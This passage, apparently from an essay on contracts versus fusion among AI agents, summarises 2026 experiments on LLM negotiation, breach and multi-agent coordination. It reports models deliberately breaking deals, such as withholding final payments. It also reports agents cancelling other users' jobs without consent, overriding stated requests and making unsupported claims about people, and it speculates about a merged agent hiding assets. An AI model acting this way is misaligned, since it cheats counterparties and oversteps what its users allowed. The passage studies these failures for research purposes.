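As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived. It could do this because the last delivery comes in week 10 and the last payment in week 11. Customers start with $200. A program that always kept its word ended with money and food worth $344 on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol ended with $366, so cheating raised its profit from the deal by about 15%. If the last payment came in week 9, the caterer would instead have a reason to skip the last delivery. Trading in small steps limits the gain from cheating on the final step but doesn't remove it, because one side always has to go last.

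Another model read the reasoning behind the breaches and classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate. Gemini was the main exception. As a caterer, it mostly breached because it ran out of ingredients or cash. The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones.

The breach rate fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the prompt told the models not to break a contract first or that the two sides would deal with each other again. When the prompt included both additions, customers earned roughly as much as the program that always kept its word, but caterers earned considerably less than the program. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, and the other side can't see the prompt. Sajja and colleagues conclude that an economy of AI agents will probably need real institutions to make contracts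 hold.

Breaches like these make contracts more expensive, which favours fusion, but they also point to a risk in fusing. An agent that withholds a final payment when nobody can punish it has the same reason to hide a factory from a joint successor, and far more to gain. Some models are also slow to recognise a cheat. When Claude Opus 5 played a caterer whose customer never paid, it lost about $20 on average before it stopped buying ingredients, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. A founder that is equally slow while handing over its assets could lose most of them.

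### Enforced payments and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues next added four ways to support cooperation. In some games, players met the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In others, they changed partners every round but could see how each new partner had behaved. A third version offered a mediator that would play for anyone who asked, and a fourth allowed contracts under which players pay each other depending on what they do. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, all the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning one, with software enforcing the result.

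A contract can make cooperating the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each gets 2. If only one cooperates, it gets 2 from the defector, who keeps 1 of its 3 points. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

| Arrangement | Share of the gain from full cooperation | Share after the better models spread |
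|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of a partner's past partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

These percentages are the share of the possible payoff that the players obtained, which differs slightly from how often they cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. The switching drives out the few cooperators when there is no arrangement, and the models that cheat or make mistakes when there is a mediator, a contract or repeated play.

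Reputation worked surprisingly badly, given how much human trade relies on it. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and did even worse when they could see the records of their partner's earlier partners. An economy of such agents could not simply copy the review systems that people use.

The mediator came second mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use it even when it would have helped them. Once the simulation removed such errors, the mediator did as well as the contracts. This kind of partial fusion had no advantage over a contract here, as Coase's benchmark predicts when everyone can see every move and enforcement is free.

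Contracts could still divide the gains unevenly. In the common-pot game, each player gets 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only about 0.85 and Qwen about 1.78, although the results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". An agent that is too generous in a one-round contract can correct its mistake in the next round, but it may be unable to do so if it is too generous about the weights in a merger.

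### Options that the buyer can reopen

The contracts in *CoopEval* could not be changed after everyone had accepted them. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines how much depends on this. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play the hold-up game from the earlier component example. Adapting the unit costs the seller 8 and raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22 (here in thousands of dollars). The buyer makes a single offer, which the seller can only accept or reject, instead of the two splitting the value evenly. The buyer can therefore offer next to nothing once the seller has spent the 8.

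Yao and colleagues took the numbers from *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011), an experiment with 960 people. It tested whether contracts protect an investment that benefits the other side. The table compares the share of all pairs in which the seller adapted the unit in the two experiments.

| Terms | What the buyer can do once the seller has decided | People | AI agents |
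|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Offer any price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | Offer any price, after hearing that 15 is common | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | Must pay 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | Buy at 15 or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | Buy at 15, or let the option lapse and offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents adapted in all 288 games with the binding option. They adapted in none of the 864 games that had a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract. Every buyer refused to sign the fixed-price contract, because a seller guaranteed 15 has no reason to adapt, and the buyer would pay 15 for an unadapted unit worth 10. Refusing ended the game with nothing for either side, so the fixed-price contract did worse than no contract. When Yao and colleagues set the fixed price below the value of an unadapted unit, every buyer signed, but still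 no seller adapted.

In theory, the renegotiable option should be useless to people too. Hoppe and Schmitz thought it might have helped because of Hart and Moore's later idea that people use a contract to judge what they deserve. A seller who expected 15 may angrily reject an offer of 1, even though the seller would be better off accepting. A buyer who foresees this will offer more, which makes it safer for the seller to adapt.

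Yao and colleagues checked whether either half of this happens with AI agents. They told each of 768 sellers that it had already adapted the unit, then offered it either 1 or half of what it had spent. Every seller accepted, and one explained that "rejecting buys no future leverage", since the two sides would never meet again. The researchers also told buyers that the seller had adapted the unit, and asked them for an offer. New buyers offered at most 1 for a unit worth 22. Claude buyers who had already played the earlier part of the game offered at least the 8 that the seller had spent in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. GPT buyers never did. On average, adapting raised the offer by no more than 1.4, so sellers were right to expect a loss.

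The models were told to maximise profit, which might have made them behave like textbook players. Yao and colleagues therefore tried removing that instruction, replacing the payoff formulas with ordinary business language, leaving out the sentence that the deal was a one-off, and no longer asking for reasons. In other games, they added a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These changes made little difference. Of the 5,194 sellers who had to decide without a binding option, two adapted. One of them, a DeepSeek seller, expected the buyer to pay the full 22. The buyer offered 1, and the seller accepted and lost 7.

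The models could also have recalled that options protect investments instead of calculating whether adapting was profitable. Yao and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers. In one case, adapting cost 30 and the option price was 21, so a seller who adapted would lose 9. Across all games where adapting would reduce the seller's profit, 184 of 185 sellers declined to adapt.

Finally, they let the seller name the price. Without a contract, all 192 sellers adapted the unit, asked for about 22 and got it. With a renegotiable option, none of the 192 adapted it. The buyer could insist on buying an adapted unit at 15, which would leave the seller with 7 after its costs, while an unadapted unit could still sell for about 10. The option was meant to protect the seller's investment but deterred it instead, and the joint value fell from 14 to 10.

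In this experiment, fusion beats a contract only when the contract can be renegotiated. A binding option achieves a value of 14, the same as a fused agent, while a renegotiable option achieves 4 less. People recover part of this difference because they resent bad offers. These agents don't resent bad offers, so they have more to gain from fusing if they can't make a contract final. The rules of the experiment made the binding option final, and Yao and colleagues leave open whether real parties could make their own contracts final. Two owners might build agents that refuse any second offer, but the owners could still renegotiate the deal themselves.

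### Uncertain supplies and vague terms

The catering contracts in ContractSim are more complex than an option to buy one unit at one price, because they cover several dishes over many weeks. For part of the study, the models had to negotiate these contracts themselves. They exchanged proposals in ordinary English for up to 50 rounds and reached an agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When supplies were certain, the contracts were close to the best possible, and some could not have been improved for one side without harming the other.

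The models did much worse when supplies were unreliable. In the hardest of the six environments, mozzarella cost either $1 or $3, anything from half to all of an order arrived, and up to two units of each ingredient spoiled before the next order. Only 3 of the 9 pairings of models agreed on contracts that could be expected to benefit both sides. When supplies were equally unreliable but the customer valued the food more highly and the caterer started with more cash, 7 of the 9 pairings did. In the four easier environments, all 9 did.

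A contract can deal with shortages by allowing the caterer to replace a missing pizza with two pastas, deliver the missing food later or accept a lower payment. Sajja and colleagues calculated that such clauses could have earned both sides more without making the contract less reliable, but the models never included any on their own. When the prompt suggested the clauses, the models added them, but this barely improved how reliably the caterer could fulfil the contract. A simple program that starts with high demands and gradually lowers them negotiated better contracts than the models did, so part of the failure was poor negotiation, which later models may correct.

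A fused agent would not need these clauses. It would look at the ingredients each week and cook whatever gave the best result for both sides. But its founders would still have to negotiate the weights, and across all six environments about 15% of the models' contracts left one side worse off than with no deal.

Vague wording in a contract can cause trouble even when nothing unexpected happens. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared contracts in code with contracts in ordinary language. In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue, and pay a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. Each also has two green chips for the neutral squares at the ends. A player who reaches the far corner earns 20 points,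 plus 5 for every chip left over. The players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they can break these promises.

The six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all date from 2025 and are older than those in the hold-up and catering experiments. Each played against a copy of itself. Without a contract, they broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. The players earned 77% of the highest possible joint score.

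A contract in code lists particular squares and who will pay for each. The software then makes the payments, and a player that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero. These contracts raised the joint score to 0.89. Under a contract in ordinary language, another model reads the whole negotiation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers that move. The type of contract made a large difference on the 20 boards where each player needs two chips from the other.

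| Arrangement | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Contract in code | 79% |
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, fewer than the two each player needed, so the players had to arrange the rest during the game. Players with a contract in code made 1.4 further arrangements per game, compared with 0.7 for those with a contract in ordinary language. When players turned down a trade, those with a contract in ordinary language cited the contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for those with a contract in code. Wyse and colleagues think the looser contracts in ordinary language led players to rely too heavily on what they had already agreed. Alternatively, the contracts in code may have helped because a short list of squares makes it easier to see which ones are missing.

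In this game, gaps in the contracts did harm because the players didn't notice them, whereas incomplete contracts usually cause problems because one side exploits the gaps. A contract with unnoticed gaps was worse than no contract. Better models would probably overlook gaps less often.

On 40 other boards, the red player could reach the goal alone and the blue player could not. Contracts in code raised the blue player's average score by 68% but gave the red player no significant benefit, so it had little reason to sign one. The red player could have bargained for better terms. With a direct route, it earns 70 points alone. If it paid for one square on the blue player's route and the blue player paid for two on the red player's, the red player would finish with 75 points and the blue player with 65. But to benefit, the red player would have to change its route to cross two blue squares. Wyse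 and colleagues suggest that the models failed to plan the contract and the route together.

A single agent that owned all the chips would not need to bargain over them. It could earn the maximum joint score if it planned both routes well, though these models might have found even that difficult. Getting the red player to agree to the merger would be harder, because it would refuse any terms that gave it less than the 70 points it could earn alone, just as Agent 2 refused a merger that would have left it with no wells.

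### How much room is left for fusion

Three of the experiments measured how much binding terms improve the joint result. They use different scales, so the rows are not directly comparable, but each row shows how much a perfect fused agent could still add.

| Experiment | What it measured | Without binding terms | With the best binding terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Joint value of the deal, at most 14 | 10 | 14 |
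| Tewolde and colleagues | Share of the gain from full cooperation | 7% | 80% |
| Wyse and colleagues | Share of the highest joint score | 77% | 89% |

The agents could therefore get most of the gains from cooperation by contract, as long as the terms were simple and the software enforced them. Enforcement cost nothing in these games, but outside the laboratory someone has to inspect the work, settle disputes and collect payments. In the hold-up game, the binding option adds 4 to the value of the deal, so the two sides would do better without it if enforcement cost 5. Fusion would then be worthwhile if it cost less than 4 per deal.

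Better AI should reduce some of these failures but not others. The vague contracts in CT-Bench and the bad deals in ContractSim were mistakes, so more capable models should make fewer of them and have less reason to fuse. The renegotiable option failed because the sellers correctly predicted what the buyers would do and therefore didn't invest. Similarly, the newer models in *CoopEval* defected almost every time in games where GPT-4o often cooperated. More capable agents will still need some way to make promises binding, and may need it more than people do.

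Short relationships probably made contracts look worse than they are. Companies that trade for years have more ways to reward each other and retaliate. In the hold-up game and CT-Bench, the two sides dealt with each other only once. ContractSim mentioned future dealings in some of its prompts, but they never took place. Only *CoopEval* tested repeated play and reputation, and it used older models and very simple games. None of the four had a court that hears evidence, and renegotiation in the hold-up game was a single offer that the other side could only accept or reject.

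Researchers also assigned the agents' goals, usually to earn as much as possible for one side. Even when Yao and colleagues removed that instruction, the models still acted as a company's sales or purchasing agent. An agent with broader goals might care what happens to its partner or refuse to cheat.

No study gave the agents the option to fuse. They could trade, sign a contract or walk away, and in *CoopEval* they could let a mediator make a move for them, but they could not permanently hand over their resources to a joint agent with agreed weights. The experiments can therefore give an upper bound on what the agents would have gained by fusing in each game, but they don't show how much of that gain would be lost in the process of fusing. To measure that, researchers would have to let the agents negotiate the weights and transfer their assets, and then check how much each had withheld.

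## 2026: Experiments comparing one shared agent with one agent per user

It is fairer to compare the results of contracts between AI agents with those of one agent that does the whole job than with a calculated maximum, because real agents often miss the maximum even when they work alone. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one coordinator serving every user with a team of agents, one per user. They used 77 scenarios across four environments, in which several users need the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The coordinator did better in all four environments, though conflicting goals explain only part of the difference.

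### A shared computing budget

In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs to run overnight. The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs results from 40 jobs for an executive meeting on Monday. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, and the later ones matter less. Omar's 40 jobs are routine, and Rosa's two can wait until Friday.

All the jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. If no agent steps in, they run side by side until the budget runs out, when each is only about a third done. If only Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's ran, they would use 99 million tokens and all finish. The users hardly disagree about this, since Omar and Rosa have both told their agents to give way if necessary. The agents only have to find out what the others need and stop the right jobs early.

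The table shows the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible, averaged over scenarios with four to sixteen users.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team without messages | 7% | 2% |
| Team with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |

Paliskara and colleagues chose the value of each job themselves. When they tried other values that kept the jobs in the same order of priority, the coordinator won in nearly the same number of scenarios.

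Larger teams may have done worse partly because a smaller share of their members did anything. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% of the agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% did, so the larger teams had fewer active members. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Low participation, late starts and tokens used on unfinished jobs were all associated with lower scores, but may not have caused them.

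The system let any agent cancel any job, and some agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because someone had to stop jobs. But a user whose agent respects other people's jobs may lose out to one whose agent doesn't.

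Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the Claude teams' scores by 13 to 57 percentage points at every team size, whether the lead controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in scenarios with four or eight users. However, the researchers told every lead to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares. They told the coordinator only "Do your best for everyone". The leads may have done better partly because they had clearer priorities.

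### Agreeing on what matters most

The second environment is a queue for changes to a shared computer program. Four users each want a change included before a release, but every change must pass automatic tests and there isn't time to test them all. In the hardest scenario, the changes need 130 minutes on a single test machine and only 105 are available. The most urgent change closes a security hole, and the least urgent adds a feature for a tutorial planned for later that month.

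Across three scenarios, teams delivered 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5, compared with 92% for the coordinator. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%. The coordinator almost always put the more valuable of two fixes first, while teams did so less than half the time.

Paliskara and colleagues then tried several ways to help the teams. These are the results for the hardest scenario:

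| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with a common goal | 81% | 58% |
| Team with a common goal and a definition of value | 100% | 59% |
| Team that knows the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Team and lead that know the order, with the last fix dropped at once | 95% | 96% |
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |

A written charter gave the agents their common goal, which was to treat the four fixes as one release and rank them by value per minute of testing. The charter clearly improved on the ordinary team in only one of six combinations of model and scenario. Some arrangements also included a definition of value, under which a fix's value depends on what would happen to its user if the fix missed the release. This definition helped Opus 5 in the hardest scenario but not Sonnet 5, which needed a fixed order and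 an instruction to drop the last fix. The arrangements with a definition of value or a fixed order had only four or five runs per scenario, so small differences between them mean little.

A fixed order of priority partly replaces the weights in a merger, because it settles whose goals count most. Once the agents had an order and knew where to set limits, they could do as well as a coordinator while still working for separate users. Here a release manager supplied the order, but users without a boss would have to bargain over it.

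### Facts that nobody acts on

In the third environment, urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. To fit one in on time, an agent must move a routine appointment and then rebook the displaced patient. Each caller has a separate agent, so teams range from 17 to 52 agents.

The facts needed for a decision sometimes come from more than one caller. Dennis Ashfold, who is 77 and takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls one agent to move next week's blood test. An hour later, his daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put him on an antibiotic. Together, the two calls mean he needs the test today.

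The table gives the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking anyone they displaced.

| Model | Team, facts in one call | Coordinator, facts in one call | Team, scattered facts | Coordinator, scattered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
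| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the team's disadvantage came from scattered facts. But in 80% of the Opus 5 teams' failures on patients with scattered facts, some agent had learned every relevant fact by the end of the run. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 69.5% of patients when they could send messages and 81.0% when they could not, though all teams could leave notes on patients' records.

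With better instructions, the teams outperformed the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues told every team agent to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, to act on what it heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Sonnet 5 teams improved from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2%.

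However, the coordinator did not get these instructions, and might have improved with them too. But the scenarios favoured the coordinator, because the researchers had selected ones where a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. The result shows that separate agents can do this job very well, but not that they would beat an equally well-instructed coordinator.

### Messages that arrive too late

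The fourth environment involves group meals and trips. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner order with a limit of $92. Darius, who has coeliac disease, wrote that he doesn't want the team to spend its budget on a special gluten-free meal for him. Two side dishes for $15.40 are enough for him. An order that respects his wish and feeds everyone else properly costs $91.90.

Paliskara and colleagues checked whether the final order or booking honoured one such request in each scenario. With Opus 5, the coordinator honoured it 88% of the time and teams did so 44% of the time. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%.

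Some agents placed the order too soon because an agent sees new messages only when its current turn ends, so it may check out before reading one. Across four models, in at least 94% of completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent a message about the request, but it had seen that message before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Agents that had seen the request honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for agents that had not.

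In about two-thirds to three-quarters of team runs, agents also made changes that went against the request, such as adding a dish that someone had declined. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made a claim about a person without evidence. House rules against overriding others or checking out early raised the success rate to 58% for Opus 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5, but agents continued to override others.

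A small software change that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages worked better. When the researchers reran failed team runs with this change, the request survived in 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% in reruns without it. Letting only a lead check out made almost no difference, because the lead could also act before it had read everything.

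### How far a coordinator resembles a fused agent

A coordinator sees every user's request and can act on all of them, so it has the pooled information and control of a fused agent. It can cancel Omar's jobs to finish Nadia's without asking another agent.

But the coordinator never had to bargain over weights, and it worked out what mattered from users who described their needs honestly. If Rosa knew that it would favour urgent work, she might not admit that hers could wait until Friday. The coordinator would then face the same problem of hidden information that can prevent a sale or a merger.

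The coordinator also had no goals to give up or assets to hand over, and nobody had to check whether it was holding anything back. The users kept their own goals and could presumably return to separate agents afterwards. A coordinator is therefore closer to a mediator than to a fused agent. The gap between 30% and 64% on the shared budget estimates the gain from pooling once everyone has accepted it, before subtracting any losses incurred in getting them to accept it.

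Even with pooling, the Opus 5 coordinator missed over a third of the possible value on the shared budget, and the Sonnet 5 coordinator missed about two-thirds.

Serving several people can be difficult in other ways. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must handle private information, different levels of authority and conflicting objectives. In the project's tests, called *Muses-Bench*, no model scored above 64.8% at arranging meetings for several users. One model scored 99.6% on protecting privacy but only 60.1% on usefulness. These models are older than those in *Worse Together*, but the privacy problem would remain for better ones, since rivals may refuse to share a coordinator because of what it would learn about them.

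### Teams with the same goal

If conflicting goals caused most of the teams' trouble, agents that share a goal should work together much better. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied such agents. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All agents in a team were copies of the same Claude model and worked on the same project.

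The task was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, and no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Even a program that treated only the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how to balance saving lives against limiting costs.

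Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The gap therefore didn't reliably grow or shrink with greater capability.

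Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Programmers kept to their own part of the software and often didn't test the whole program. Those who noticed that it was missing patients were less likely to fix it than an agent working alone. Across all five models, a single agent had a 24-point advantage on the sepsis task, but this shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

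The most reliable remedy combined a safety specification written by the manager with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

The teams' programs treated fewer patients, which saved money, so they struck a different balance between saving money and safety rather than simply doing worse. It was as if someone had lowered the weight on safety in a weighted sum. Two founders might bargain carefully over such weights and build a successor that accepts them, but the balance could still shift when the successor divides its work among many copies. The founders would have to check how the whole system behaves as well as the goals of each copy.

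*CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of coding agents a shared goal. According to its documentation, pairs in which each agent added one feature succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that added both. Wrong expectations about the partner accounted for 42% of the failures, broken commitments for 32% and poor communication for 26%. Neither agent had anything to gain by breaking its word, so the broken commitments were not commitment problems in the economic sense. The models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

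### When every copy makes the same choice

Agents can also interfere with each other because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave each agent one job to run on either of two servers. Server A had been out of service but could now complete six jobs, while server B could complete two. Nine agents had one last chance to choose, and all of them learned that A was working again. Seven should have chosen A and two should have chosen B, which would have completed eight jobs.

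With four of the five models, all or nearly all the agents chose A, so about six jobs finished and B stood idle. With the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the agents sent too many jobs to B and completed fewer than five on average.

The researchers had told each agent to complete only its own job, so the experiment didn't test agents with a common goal. But selfishness doesn't explain the result. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of succeeding at A and is certain to succeed at B. A purely selfish agent that expected the others to choose A would choose B, which would also help the group. The agents failed to spread out because they had identical information and reacted to it the same way, like the rescue robots that both search the same valley.

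A shared goal alone wouldn't solve this. Suppose nine identical agents want to complete as many jobs as possible but cannot communicate. The best they can do is each choose A with a probability of about 74%, which completes 7.4 jobs on average instead of 8. Ezaki and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which the agents shared an objective, but those given the same identifier still all made the same choice.

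Small differences between the agents helped some models. When each agent saw a different random number, with no instructions on how to use it, GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6 jobs to 7.25 and Gemini's from about 5 to 7.25. Giving the whole group the same number had no such effect. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A whatever number it saw. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a coordinating AI could assign each job to a server, but have not tested this.

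### The cost of passing context

Agents that divide a task must also tell one another what they need to know. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls the expense of doing so contextual transaction cost and proposes a formula for each step of the work:

cost = a·τ + b·H + c·C + d·D + e·V + f·G

Here τ is the text and time used, H is the number of handovers between agents, C is information lost in summaries, D is drift in meaning, V is the work of checking, and G is the burden of oversight. The weights a to f set how much each counts. If the agent who hears about Dennis's antibiotic has to tell the agent handling his appointment, the message takes time, might leave out the name of the drug, and may need checking. None of this depends on whether the agents have different goals.

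Liu argues that adding agents is worthwhile only if the gains from specialising, working in parallel, using different approaches and checking one another's work exceed the added overhead. The evidence comes mostly from a simulation of 8,000 tasks, whose results partly reflect the overhead that Liu built into it. Liu also ran small trials with real models. In 12 runs each with commercial models, a single agent scored 92.0 for quality and agents with a shared memory scored 94.1, but the index of context overhead rose from 0.9 to 9.8. Liu's measure of efficiency favours the single agent, partly because its definition counts context overhead against a team.

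Customer service may be especially hard to divide among agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared one agent with a team in conversations with simulated users under a written policy. With the same simulator throughout, the single agent was the better choice at every level of capability tested, and much cheaper. Users reveal what they want bit by bit, so nobody can divide the work in advance. The study tested only one type of team.

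In Dai's comparison of merging and trading, the cost of passing context between parts of a merged agent is part of k, the agent's running cost. If contracts cost 3 per period and the discount factor is 0.95, founders should pay at most 50 to merge when k is 0.5, but at most 30 when k is 1.5. Separate agents have to pass context too, so the advantage of merging depends on whether it reduces the number of handovers or makes them easier.

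### What shared values would change

The experiments point to several different losses, and giving the agents common values would affect each differently.

| Loss | Would common values remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a deal or holding up a partner | Yes | A binding contract |
| Exaggerating a need to get more of a resource | Yes, after the merger | Proof of what each user needs |
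| Disagreement about priorities | Only if the agents also know the weights | An agreed order |
| Overriding another user's request | Partly | Limits on what each agent can change |
| Leaving a problem to someone else | No | A lead with responsibility for the whole |
| Acting before the facts arrive | No | Software that makes agents read messages first |
| Identical agents making the same choice | No | Different roles or random numbers |

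Common values may prevent only some overrides. An agent that cancels a rival's job may be serving its own user, and common values would remove that motive. But an agent that orders Darius the expensive meal may be trying to be kind. To avoid overriding him, it would need to know what he wants, and possibly to give his judgement more weight than its own.

The experiments also support Hanson's doubt that matching values are enough for good coordination. The coordinator succeeded largely because one agent had all the information and could act on it. A fused agent small enough to operate this way would avoid conflicts between its founders' goals and most of the work of passing messages. If its task were too large for one agent, it would have to run many copies, which could neglect problems, act on old information or all choose the same server. Fusion would then prevent only the losses from conflicting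 goals, unless the founders also designed a better way to divide the work. Separate owners could adopt many of the same improvements without merging.
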